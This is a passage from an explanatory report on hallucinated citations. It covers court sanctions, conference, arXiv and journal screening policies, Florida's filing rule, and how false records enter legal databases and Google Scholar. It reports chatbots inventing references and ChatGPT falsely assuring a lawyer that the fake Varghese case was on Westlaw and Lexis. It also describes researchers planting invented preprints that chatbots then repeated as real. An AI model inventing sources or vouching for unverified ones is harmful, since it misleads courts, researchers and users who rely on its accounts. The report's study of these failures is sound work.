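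In *Whiting*, the same court did not need to decide whether AI was involved. According to LawNext, its position was that no filing should contain a citation, however generated, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. Under this rule, a court can avoid the difficult task of finding out which program wrote what, and lawyers must check every citation even if they use a better tool.

A lawyer also cannot pass the duty to someone else. Howe relied on staff to supervise CoCounsel's work, and the judges found this inadequate. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* trusted an outline from a senior colleague, and the local lawyer in *Couvrette* trusted the lead lawyer. In each case, several people handled the document, and each could assume that someone else had checked it.

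The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, leaves some room for the argument that it makes little sense to pay for a vetted legal database and then check everything again by hand. Vaquill quotes the association's 2024 ethics opinion, under which the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI means generative AI). A lawyer might reasonably spend less time confirming that a case exists if software copied the citation directly from a database.

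*Gharavi* suggests that some judges will also be more forgiving when an error comes from a source that lawyers normally trust. But that case involved one bad citation, and the court found no recklessness or bad faith, so it would be a poor defense for a lawyer who let a tool write the argument and never opened the cited cases.

The extra work is usually manageable. Checking all 27 legal citations in the *Lacey* brief at 15 minutes each would have taken less than seven hours, and the two firms paid $31,100. Howe had already spent six hours editing his first draft, and searching for three quotations would have taken far less time.

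The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how dangerous the errors were, because courts also punish how lawyers respond once the errors are found. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had been more forthcoming. In another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had filed two invented citations promptly admitted the error and took steps that satisfied the court, according to WSBA. The firm avoided sanctions, although its citations were as false as those in *Couvrette*.

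## Citation screening by conferences, preprint servers, publishers and courts

Courts usually deal with false citations one filing at a time, after a judge or an opponent has noticed them. Academic conferences have started to check every paper for them. This catches more fabrications but also exposes every honest author to false alarms. An author who is wrongly flagged may only have to send a quick email, but can also lose an accepted paper.

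### The ACL 2026 rejections

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs one of the main conferences on language technology. Reviewers for its 2026 meeting found many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected the submissions that contained them. Other papers with nonexistent references were accepted.

ACL's program chairs then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers. They explained that these papers no longer had to be anonymous, which suggests confidentiality had kept the chairs from using the software earlier. Senior members of the program committee examined every flagged citation to confirm the cited work did not exist. More than 100 papers failed, and the chairs rejected them all.

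Whether a person or a chatbot had invented the reference made no difference. The chairs argued that a fabricated citation compromises the whole document and that other researchers may copy the citation. They acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could not just delete the fabricated reference and publish.

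The chairs' statement does not describe any way to appeal or give the number of flags that the committee overturned, which could be large. In December 2025, GPTZero ran its checker on 300 papers submitted to ICLR and flagged 90, but human reviewers confirmed a fabrication in only 50. If ACL's software was equally accurate, the committee cleared about 80 papers in addition to the 100 it rejected. *HalluCitation Matters*, which studied earlier conferences in the same field, confirmed only a tenth of the papers it flagged. At that rate, the committee would have cleared about 900.

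The human check therefore probably protected many honest authors. It would not have helped an author whose real source the committee also failed to find, and because there was no appeal, that author had no obvious way to give the committee the source.

### ICLR and EMNLP

Conference organizers are turning to software partly because of the number of papers they receive. Fortune (2026) reports that submissions to the main research track at NeurIPS rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025.

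ICLR's organizers treat a hallucinated reference as a breach of their code of ethics and reject the paper. For the 2026 conference, they used detection tools to find papers that seemed to contain a lot of AI-generated text, then passed these to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of submissions. They promised to act only if a chair found concrete evidence, because the tools can be wrong. The organizers can also reject a reviewer's own papers if the reviewer submits a review containing hallucinated references.

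A text detector could easily miss a human-sounding paper with one invented reference. EMNLP, another major conference on language technology, instead had GPTZero check every reference in every submission, and senior committee members reviewed the references it flagged. Its *Call for Main Conference Papers* warned that papers with hallucinated citations might be rejected and that all their authors might be ineligible for the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

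The organizers announced the results on August 28. According to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells its own reference checker, they rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors. A paper failed if it met either of two conditions:

- At least one reference had a title that does not exist.
- At least three references had serious author errors, meaning that at least half the authors did not match the intended work.

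The penalty was milder than the one threatened in the call for papers. Authors could not enter their rejected papers in EMNLP 2026, but the organizers recommended further restrictions in 2027 only for the 35 authors with more than one rejected paper. The organizers also referred the cases to ACL's publication ethics committee.

The rejected papers averaged about 4.5 authors, and most of those authors probably had nothing to do with the faulty reference. ACL's ethics policy gives some basis for penalizing them anyway, since every author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. But the policy describes this as a duty to ensure that questions about accuracy are properly investigated and resolved. This supports asking authors to explain a flagged reference more than it supports punishing them all automatically.

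### Unverifiable or nonexistent?

EACL, the conference of ACL's European chapter, will also use GPTZero for its 2027 meeting to detect references that "do not exist in academic databases". Senior committee members will check the references it flags. They may reject a paper with "any unverifiable reference" and bar its authors from the 2027 and 2028 conferences.

A real work can be unverifiable. A ministry report from the 1980s might be on a library shelf in Lisbon but in no database, and a committee member in another country might have no practical way to find it. The thresholds EMNLP applied are narrower than EACL's wording, and the difference matters in several common cases.

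| Reference | "Any unverifiable reference" | EMNLP's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented article in a real journal | Rejection | Rejection |
| Genuine report that the committee cannot find | Possible rejection | No rejection, unless the committee wrongly decides that the report does not exist |
| Invented report from an obscure agency | Possible rejection | No rejection, unless the committee can show that the report does not exist |
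| One or two real titles with mostly wrong authors | Possible rejection | No rejection |
| Three real titles with mostly wrong authors | Possible rejection | Rejection |

The two standards differ most on references that nobody can confirm as real or fabricated. The broader rule would put at risk all 13 publications that *Nature*'s news team could not resolve, while a rule requiring confirmation that a reference does not exist would not affect them.

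Confirming that a source does not exist is harder than failing to find it. If a reference gives a journal issue, a checker can read the table of contents, but an internal report may have nothing comparable. Someone could therefore get around EMNLP's standard by attributing a fake reference to an obscure source. The standard also allows a couple of chimeras. These weaknesses seem acceptable when the alternative is to reject papers that cite unusual sources in good faith.

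Even a rule about nonexistent titles requires judgment, because a reference to a real paper can give a title that does not exist. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran a checker on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools that retrieve real papers. The checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were genuine. Some had no DOI, some appeared under the title of a different version, and one was missing a word, so that "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen".

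Asking the author would settle many of these cases. Someone who has read an unindexed report can usually send a copy or a photograph of the title page, which would resolve a false alarm in a few minutes. EACL's policy neither requires nor rules out this step.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv has a longer penalty and a higher standard of proof. On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Hallucinated references count as evidence, as do leftover comments from a chatbot.

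After the one-year ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. Dietterich gave no end date for this requirement. It could hurt authors more than the ban, because they could no longer use arXiv to share work before peer review, which is largely why researchers use it.

According to The Next Web, a moderator must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it. TechCrunch reports that authors can appeal. These are sensible protections for such a severe penalty, but authors may not know about them. Tay points out that Dietterich explained the policy in a thread on X rather than on a formal page of arXiv's website.

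A chatbot's comment left in the text fits the standard better than a nonexistent reference does, because it shows both that the authors used AI and that they did not read the result. A nonexistent reference shows that they did not check it, but not necessarily that a chatbot wrote it. The section chair also has to be sure that the work does not exist, and a failed search is far from incontrovertible evidence of that.

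The title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests that some observers doubt the ban will have much effect. The estimate that nearly four in five fabricated references get past arXiv's moderators supports that doubt. A rare but severe penalty may still make authors more careful, though it will fall on a small and somewhat arbitrary share of those who deserve it.

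### Publishers

Journals can ask an author to fix a reference before deciding on a paper. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with concerning references back to their authors. It usually rejects a submission if those references make up more than a small proportion of the citations or substantially damage the manuscript's integrity. Sending an article back gives an author who cited an obscure but genuine work a chance to defend it.

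PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. Its head of publication ethics said it does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to judge. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage did not respond in the short time available.

*The Lancet* has a stricter process, which its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert described to 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. When a paper arrives, software flags references it cannot verify in existing databases, and editors investigate anything doubtful. If they find inappropriate hallucinated references, they reject the paper, even if they had already begun to accept it. Kleinert said current tools cannot always recognize highly realistic fakes, and publishers need to agree on how to handle the ones they find.

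According to 李 and 梅 (2026) in *谁的锅？*, the *Science* journals also use automated reference checks, and a spokesperson said the journals had found no fabricated references in their published papers. This is encouraging, but how much so depends on how many fabrications the software misses.

Publishers face a harder choice when a paper is already published, because they must decide whether to retract or correct it. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, partly because this might make other authors more careful. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the reference's role in supporting the results. Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, prefers a correction when one or two fabricated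 references are incidental to the findings.

The case for a proportionate response seems stronger. A made-up reference in an introduction shows carelessness, but it does not make the paper's measurements wrong. A mostly fabricated reference list is more serious. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after it could not verify 25 of its 46 references. Gaps in an index are unlikely to explain that many.

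Fabricated references also affect the people they name. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving Richardson's work. Contacting the supposed author is also a good check, since authors usually know whether they wrote something.

### Florida's filing rule

In Florida, whoever signs a court filing is responsible for checking its citations. The Florida Supreme Court (2026) amended the state's rules on May 28, effective June 15, so that anyone signing a filing also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to people representing themselves as well as to lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *Florida Supreme Court issues new AI rules for lawyers*. Walter's *Rules Round-Up* lists a reprimand, contempt and striking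 the document among the possible sanctions.

Local courts in Florida had imposed differing requirements to disclose AI use or certify that someone had checked the result. The Florida Supreme Court wanted one statewide approach.

According to The Florida Bar, judges on Florida's appeals courts had asked for changes to the rule well before the amendment. UNC Law Library sees the amendment as a sign of how much work false citations create for court staff. In *A Positive Step*, dwlangham (2026) notes that the Florida Supreme Court adopted it without inviting public comment first but then allowed 75 days for it.

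Most US entries in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who may not know what signing a court filing commits them to. With a rule that cited cases must exist, they can at least read the requirement in plain words. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) finds it close to absurd to tell lawyers this, since it should go without saying, and for lawyers that objection is fair.

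The rule covers invented cases, and the phrase "accurately cited" clearly covers a wrong case name or page number too. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a real case that does not support the argument. Signers must separately represent that there are good grounds for the document, which should rule out the worst citations of this kind.

The rule is relatively easy to follow for people who cite unusual sources, because it does not depend on any index. A lawyer who relies on an unpublished or foreign decision can comply by reading it and citing it correctly, and can give the judge a copy if anyone questions it. The day after Florida acted, federal judge Barksdale proposed a similar change to Rule 11, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*.

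### Checking the other side's citations

Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland*, where the court refused to award legal fees to opponents who had not reported the fabrications.

In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations to cases that turned out not to exist. The judge wrote that lawyers must complete "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases and that the court should not be the last line of defense. The lawyer escaped sanctions because he had not cited any nonexistent cases himself.

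Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of a pet dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing that they were fake, and later drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, which the trial court adopted. On appeal, the court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on the cases, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had failed to object and had put them in the proposed order.

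Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. He says that lawyers in the past might have checked an opponent's citation only if it looked questionable or supported an unusual point. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, replies that lawyers have to read the cases anyway to answer the arguments that rely on them.

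Dawson is right about the cases that matter to a dispute. But the opponents' clients pay for the work, and if a court then denies them legal fees, they are left with the bill for someone else's fabrications. It would be fairer to reduce an award for the time that an early check would have saved than to refuse it. The *Torres* decision is easier to defend because the lawyer there had repeated the fake cases in a document that the judge was asked to sign.

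### Requiring an identifier

None of these rules limits citations to an approved index or requires an identifier for every source. Several readers proposed something close to this in comments on Retraction Watch's report about the *Lancet* audit. One suggested what would in effect be a closed allowlist, with authors linking each reference to PubMed or a similar site and journals rejecting links to other domains. Another wanted a DOI for every reference, with an ISBN or web address for the rare works that lack one.

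A third reader pointed to a 2025 paper in a materials science journal with at least nine apparently fabricated references whose DOIs did not work. Even a simple identifier check could have caught these. The reader had found the paper, along with more than 300 other suspicious articles, by searching reference lists for the placeholder authors "Doe J" and "Smith J".

Many works have no DOI, however. Fewer than half of the genuine references in Kim and colleagues' computer science benchmark had one, and the share is probably lower in fields that rely on archives, government reports or small regional journals. The reader who wanted DOIs suggested fee waivers for small community publishers, but these would do little for a 1970s report whose publisher no longer exists. Another commenter noticed that *The Lancet* had published the audit itself without DOIs in its reference list, so that journal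 would also have to change its practice.

Accepting web addresses would be more inclusive, but anyone can create a web page. A journal would still have to check that each address or identifier leads to the right work.

Identifiers may be more useful for producing references than for checking them. In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the aging brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. 李 and 梅 report that the commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs to format as references and had not checked the result. If the IDs were correct, they pointed to real papers, and the errors arose during formatting. A journal that accepted PubMed IDs directly could use ordinary software to copy the records, and still let authors type in references to works that have no ID.

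## How false records enter vetted collections and open indexes

Software that copies references straight from a database avoids formatting errors, but it copies false records as readily as genuine ones. A closed allowlist is most vulnerable when documents are being admitted to the collection, while open verification is most vulnerable when a false record appears somewhere the checker will look. Most of the documented cases began by accident, and the best known began with a judge's attempt to warn people.

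### How *Varghese* got into Westlaw and Lexis

Before the sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT for its source for *Varghese*. According to the exchange reproduced in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT replied that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. That was false at the time, but both databases contained the text of the case for a few days in June 2023.

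Judge Castel attached the fake opinion to the sanctions decision, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to an account from UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis took in the full text along with the rest of the decision and turned the fake opinion's citations into live links, which led to other fake cases. The law librarian who wrote the account had suspected trouble and emailed contacts at the companies the next morning, though this probably didn't affect the outcome. Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image of the fake opinion.

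The sanctions decision was genuine, and a legal database has to include it, but approving it also let in everything attached to it. Nobody set out to fool the publishers. An AI tool restricted to either database could have retrieved the fake opinion during those days and cited it with a working link.

Even lawyers who knew the cases were fake made a similar mistake. In a footnote to the *Mata v. Avianca* sanctions order, Castel mentions that the sanctioned lawyers' counsel listed three of the fake cases in a brief's table of authorities, which lists the sources the brief relies on. Counsel quickly caught and corrected the error.

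The databases' correction seems to have held. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one court, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, had cited *Varghese*, and it did so as an example of the danger. These counts leave out lawyers' briefs, but they suggest that a vetted collection can recover quickly when it has an owner willing to fix it. *Varghese* was also the most famous fake case in the country, so an obscure one might have stayed in the databases longer.

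### Warning labels on court opinions

Courts now discuss fake citations so often that both companies routinely label the opinions that do so. UNC Law Library counted the labeled opinions on June 5, 2026, and compared the problem's scale with Charlotin's database of court decisions.

| US opinions, early June 2026 | Labeled on Lexis | Labeled on Westlaw | In Charlotin's database |
|---|---|---|---|
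| Federal | 673 | 645 | About 720 |
| State or territorial | 216 | 152 | About 340 |
| Total | 889 | 797 | 1,058 |

If the three lists largely overlap, Westlaw had labeled about 90% of the federal decisions in Charlotin's database but only about 45% of the state ones. Some of the remaining state decisions may never have entered Westlaw, so they do no harm there. Others may be in Westlaw without a label. The counts do not show how many fall into each group.

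Westlaw and Lexis both keep false citations in the opinion, because they are part of the official record, but try not to link them to anything. In its notice, Westlaw describes them as "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and adds that they are not attributable to the court. The new Lexis notice uses a more cautious phrase, "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". This wording seems better suited to cases such as *Whiting*, where the judges made no finding about AI. It would also be accurate if a judge had introduced the fake citation, which UNC Law Library notes has happened at least once.

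Removing the links matters because many fake citations use the volume and page number of a real case. Both databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one, so a reader who followed the link would have found a genuine opinion. Lexis designed its new system to prevent this by isolating suspect citations from the linking software.

The notices may work less well for AI tools than for people. A retrieval tool often splits documents into short passages and gives the model only the most relevant ones. Unless the software attaches the notice to every passage, the model could receive a paragraph that repeats a false quotation but not the notice at the top of the opinion. Westlaw's notice can also take a day or two to appear after an opinion arrives.

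### Approved collections can change

An allowlist's owner may approve a collection for reasons that later stop being true. PubMed Central, best known as an archive of journal articles, has started to include preprints under a pilot program, according to the supplement to *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. An allowlist that approved the archive for its peer-reviewed articles now also admits papers that no journal has reviewed, although nobody edited the list.

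The reviewed articles can contain false records too, as the *Lancet* audit showed. A strict allowlist would stop a system from citing the invented works, but the system could still cite an affected article for a claim that rests on one of them. Tay warns that such errors are especially risky in reviews and evidence syntheses, where authors can repeat one unreliable paper's claim until it looks like a consensus.

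In Tay's assessment, academic search tools built on scholarly indexes almost never invent references, but they do inherit errors from those indexes. The choice of index therefore matters, because users have little reason to suspect a neatly formatted reference.

### Google Scholar entries with no publication behind them

Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar finds a reference in a paper but cannot locate the cited work, it may create an entry from the reference alone. The entry is labeled "CITATION" and has no abstract and usually no link to a full text, but it does have a citation count. Tay suspects that several papers must cite a work before Google Scholar creates an entry for it.

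Many of these entries are useful. Tay's own blog posts have them because scholars have cited the posts, and a book that exists only in print might have one too. But the same process can create an entry for a work that does not exist.

In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026), who edits an education journal, describes finding a submitted manuscript that cited a 2021 article Williamson had never written, "Education governance and datafication". A Google search turned up the same title credited to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva in a different journal in 2022, but that article did not exist either. The invented work had 43 citations on Google Scholar by the time Tay examined it.

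The false reference may not have come from a chatbot. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and Tay thinks people could have created it by misremembering or merging real papers. But Tay also warns that the citing papers come from poor sources, so their dates may be wrong. A paper really published in 2019 could not have cited a 2021 article unless it gave the article an earlier date.

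Such entries are becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues looked for references that Google Scholar already listed as citations in other papers but that they could not match to any real publication. The share of these references rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections they audited. Some are probably genuine works that no index has picked up, so the rise is better evidence of a problem than the total is.

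A Google Scholar entry therefore no longer proves that a work exists. Web search has the same weakness. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the invented education paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognized the fake by finding a social media post about it, but its answers varied with the prompt. Veerbeek's audit might also have missed a fake this popular, because it used a model with web search to clear references.

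Library software can make a false reference look more credible. Tay describes systems that turn a reference on a journal's website into what looks like a library catalog record, which a reader could then use to request a copy. The reader would probably not learn that the work didn't exist until a librarian failed to find it.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear safer in this respect because they do not seem to create entries for references they cannot match. However, if their matching is too loose, they may attach a fake reference to a real paper with a similar title, which gives that paper an undeserved citation and sends readers to the wrong source. The legal databases made much the same error when they linked fake cases to real ones.

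### When three citations count as proof

Zhao and colleagues accepted a title without finding the work itself if it had a Google Scholar citation entry with at least three citations, or if the exact title appeared in at least three Google Scholar records. They explain in their supplement that they chose three so that a fake title could not pass just because Google Scholar had indexed the paper where it first appeared.

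The rule suits their purpose, since they preferred to underestimate the number of fabricated references rather than exaggerate it. They still found a sharp rise with other thresholds, but every alternative they report was more lenient than the main rule, so the comparison cannot show how many fakes the main rule let through. Nor can their hand checks, because they hand-checked only references that had failed to match.

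The invented education paper has 43 citations, so it would pass easily. It would pass even if the citing papers listed different authors and journals for it, because the rule compares only titles.

The rule's failure rate depends on how often the same invented title appears in several papers. Spennemann's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) examined this fake using 137 papers found through Google Scholar and Google. The false references combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in different ways, and nearly 30% were duplicates. Spennemann also had an AI system write ten essays on datafication and school governance. Most of their references were genuine or partly accurate, but 9.2% were invented, and one of those exactly matched the most common version of the fake.

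Models can repeat an invented reference, and a title made from a field's usual keywords is probably more likely to recur than an unusual one. But Spennemann started with a fake that was already known for spreading, so the 30% is not an estimate of the chance that a newly invented reference will reappear elsewhere.

Two other studies suggest that most do not. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, nearly all the titles that at least three models cited had a match in an index. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on a series of related questions, counted how often a wrong reference from the first answer reappeared in a later one. GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (about 5%) and GPT-5-thinking repeated 21 of 223 (about 9%). These figures come from single conversations, in which the earlier mistake was still in the model's context but the later questions may not have called for the same work.

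Three citations are not enough to show that a title is almost certainly real. Zhao and colleagues applied their rule only to titles that had failed to match in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Most genuine papers had already matched, so fakes could make up a much larger share of the remaining titles. Nobody seems to have measured that share.

The effect on their total is probably small. If the rule wrongly accepted one in 20 fabricated references, for example, their estimate for 2025 would rise from 146,932 to about 155,000, which would not change any of their conclusions. The same rule is riskier in a checker used every day, because a fake with three citations passes every time and each new paper that cites it makes it look more credible.

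A checker could learn more from the same search by comparing the details each citing paper gives for the work. References to a real work should mostly agree on its authors, journal and year, apart from differences between a preprint and its published version. Most references to the invented education paper disagree on these details. This test would become less useful as authors copied the most popular version of a fake, but it would still be better than counting how often the title appears.

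Agreement among papers doesn't prove that a citation is correct either. The sixteen papers that gave the same wrong title for AugMix had a common source, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether models will also learn these fakes in training. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's invented references from open-access papers. Tay doubts that earlier errors had this effect, because they make up a tiny fraction of the training text. Niimi's experiment partly supports Tay's view. GPT-4.1 began to reproduce real references more accurately only once the cited papers had around 90 citations, about twice as many as the invented education paper had. For now, a model seems more likely to pick up a particular fake from a web search than from its training data.

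### Deliberate false records

The clearest deliberate case was an experiment in early 2024, when researchers made up a condition called bixonimania to test whether AI systems would recognize it as fake. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that the researchers published two blog posts and placed two papers on a preprint server. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and one title included the phrase "A Real B.S. Design". Chatbots nevertheless began to describe the condition as real. In an interview about the experiment, Osmanovic Thunström called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" and had not expected them to have so much influence.

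Pacheco-Torgal (2026) recounts that an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal in the Springer Nature group, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition linked to blue light. *Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, after *Nature* asked about it.

Neither safeguard is designed to catch this. The preprint existed, so the article's reference to it was not fabricated, and a record lookup would have found the right title and author. An allowlist that included the preprint server would have admitted the preprint, and one limited to peer-reviewed journals might still have admitted the *Cureus* article that repeated its claim.

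Pacheco-Torgal blames the lack of checking before publication more than the language models. That seems fair for the journal article, whose authors and reviewers could have opened the preprint, although only people who know the language would recognize its author's name as a joke. The researchers wanted careful readers to be able to spot the fake. Someone with a financial motive would presumably leave fewer clues, which could make the fake harder to detect.

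Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes another case. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, used Google Scholar to check recent citations of her work and found that one of the citing publications appeared to be a rewritten version of a preprint she and two colleagues had posted on arXiv. They followed it to a network of fake articles. It remained unclear who benefited, or whether the purpose was to raise somebody's citation count.

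Fake articles of this kind are harder to deal with than an empty Google Scholar entry because a checker that looks for a document will find one. The text may be largely accurate if it comes from real research. A reference to such an article would pass a record lookup, and perhaps a comparison with the source, but it would credit the wrong people.

Nobody appears to have measured how often either safeguard is deliberately gamed. The audits count false references without establishing why anyone included them, and the growth in Google Scholar's unmatched entries could come entirely from careless use of AI. The known cases are also a poor sample, because a successful manipulation would look like an ordinary record. The bixonimania researchers disclosed their own fake, and the network was discovered because it had cited somebody who checked.

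This makes it unclear which safeguard is harder to game. An allowlist has fewer points of entry, and its owner can inspect each one, but a false document that gets in is available to every user with the owner's apparent approval. An open checker searches indexes that almost anyone can add to, although a person reviewing its results can still reject a suspicious record. The accidental cases are evidence for a small collection with an attentive owner. They are less informative about lists of approved websites, whose owners may never see most of the pages.

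### Comparing the repairs

No single repair would have dealt with all three of the best-documented false records.

| Repair | Fake *Varghese* opinion | Invented education paper | Bixonimania preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the record | Worked within days | Would leave the papers that cite it | Did not correct the article that cited one |
| Retraction | Does not apply, because no court issued the opinion | Could apply only to papers that cite it | Dealt with the journal article |
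| Showing where the record came from | Warns readers of the sanctions decision | Marks the entry as a citation without a document | Identifies the papers as preprints but not as inventions |
| Searching a second index | Misleading at first, because both databases had copied the same decision | Useful, if the other index does not create entries from citations | Little help, because the preprints existed |
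| Opening the source | Reveals the watermark in the judge's PDF | Finds no paper to open | Can reveal the joke name and title |

A company that controls an index can remove records quickly, but if Google Scholar deleted every entry without a document, it would also delete entries for print-only books and other genuine works. Checkers now search Google Scholar to avoid flagging such works as fabricated, so those false alarms would return.

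Retraction is slower and depends on publishers, which rarely acted on the papers in the *Lancet* audit. A retracted paper still exists, so a checker has to look up its status separately. Existing citations to it also remain, and the citing authors may not know about the retraction.

The most useful addition to an index would probably be the origin of each record. A checker could then treat an entry supplied by a publisher as good evidence and an entry inferred from other papers' references as a reason to look further. Google Scholar already labels its citation entries and lets users filter them out, but Tay suggests that stronger warnings may be necessary.

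Searching several indexes helps only if they got their records independently. According to Tay, OpenAlex used to include only works it could match with Crossref records, so for those works a match in both was closer to one confirmation than two. Many AI search tools also rely on Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, so two tools can agree because they share a source. A checker's developer should find out where each index gets its data before counting matches.

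Opening the source takes the most work but is the hardest check to fool with a false record. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes how a librarian named Waite investigated two references in a paper that a colleague could not find. Waite looked in the journal issues where the cited articles should have been and found different articles. A search for the remaining references showed that 12 of the paper's 14 did not exist. The paper had appeared in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal that would have been on many allowlists.

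Citations are harder to check without access to paid databases, particularly in law. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* reports, from a quick look through recent entries in Charlotin's database, that most filings with fabricated citations included at least one invented Westlaw number. A free index often cannot confirm or disprove such numbers. One lawyer in the article could use Westlaw only at a nearby law library during opening hours.

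Attaching a copy of the cited case would spare the judge and the opponent from searching a paid database. But the copy would have to come from the court or the database, unlike the copy of *Varghese* filed in *Mata*, which ChatGPT wrote.
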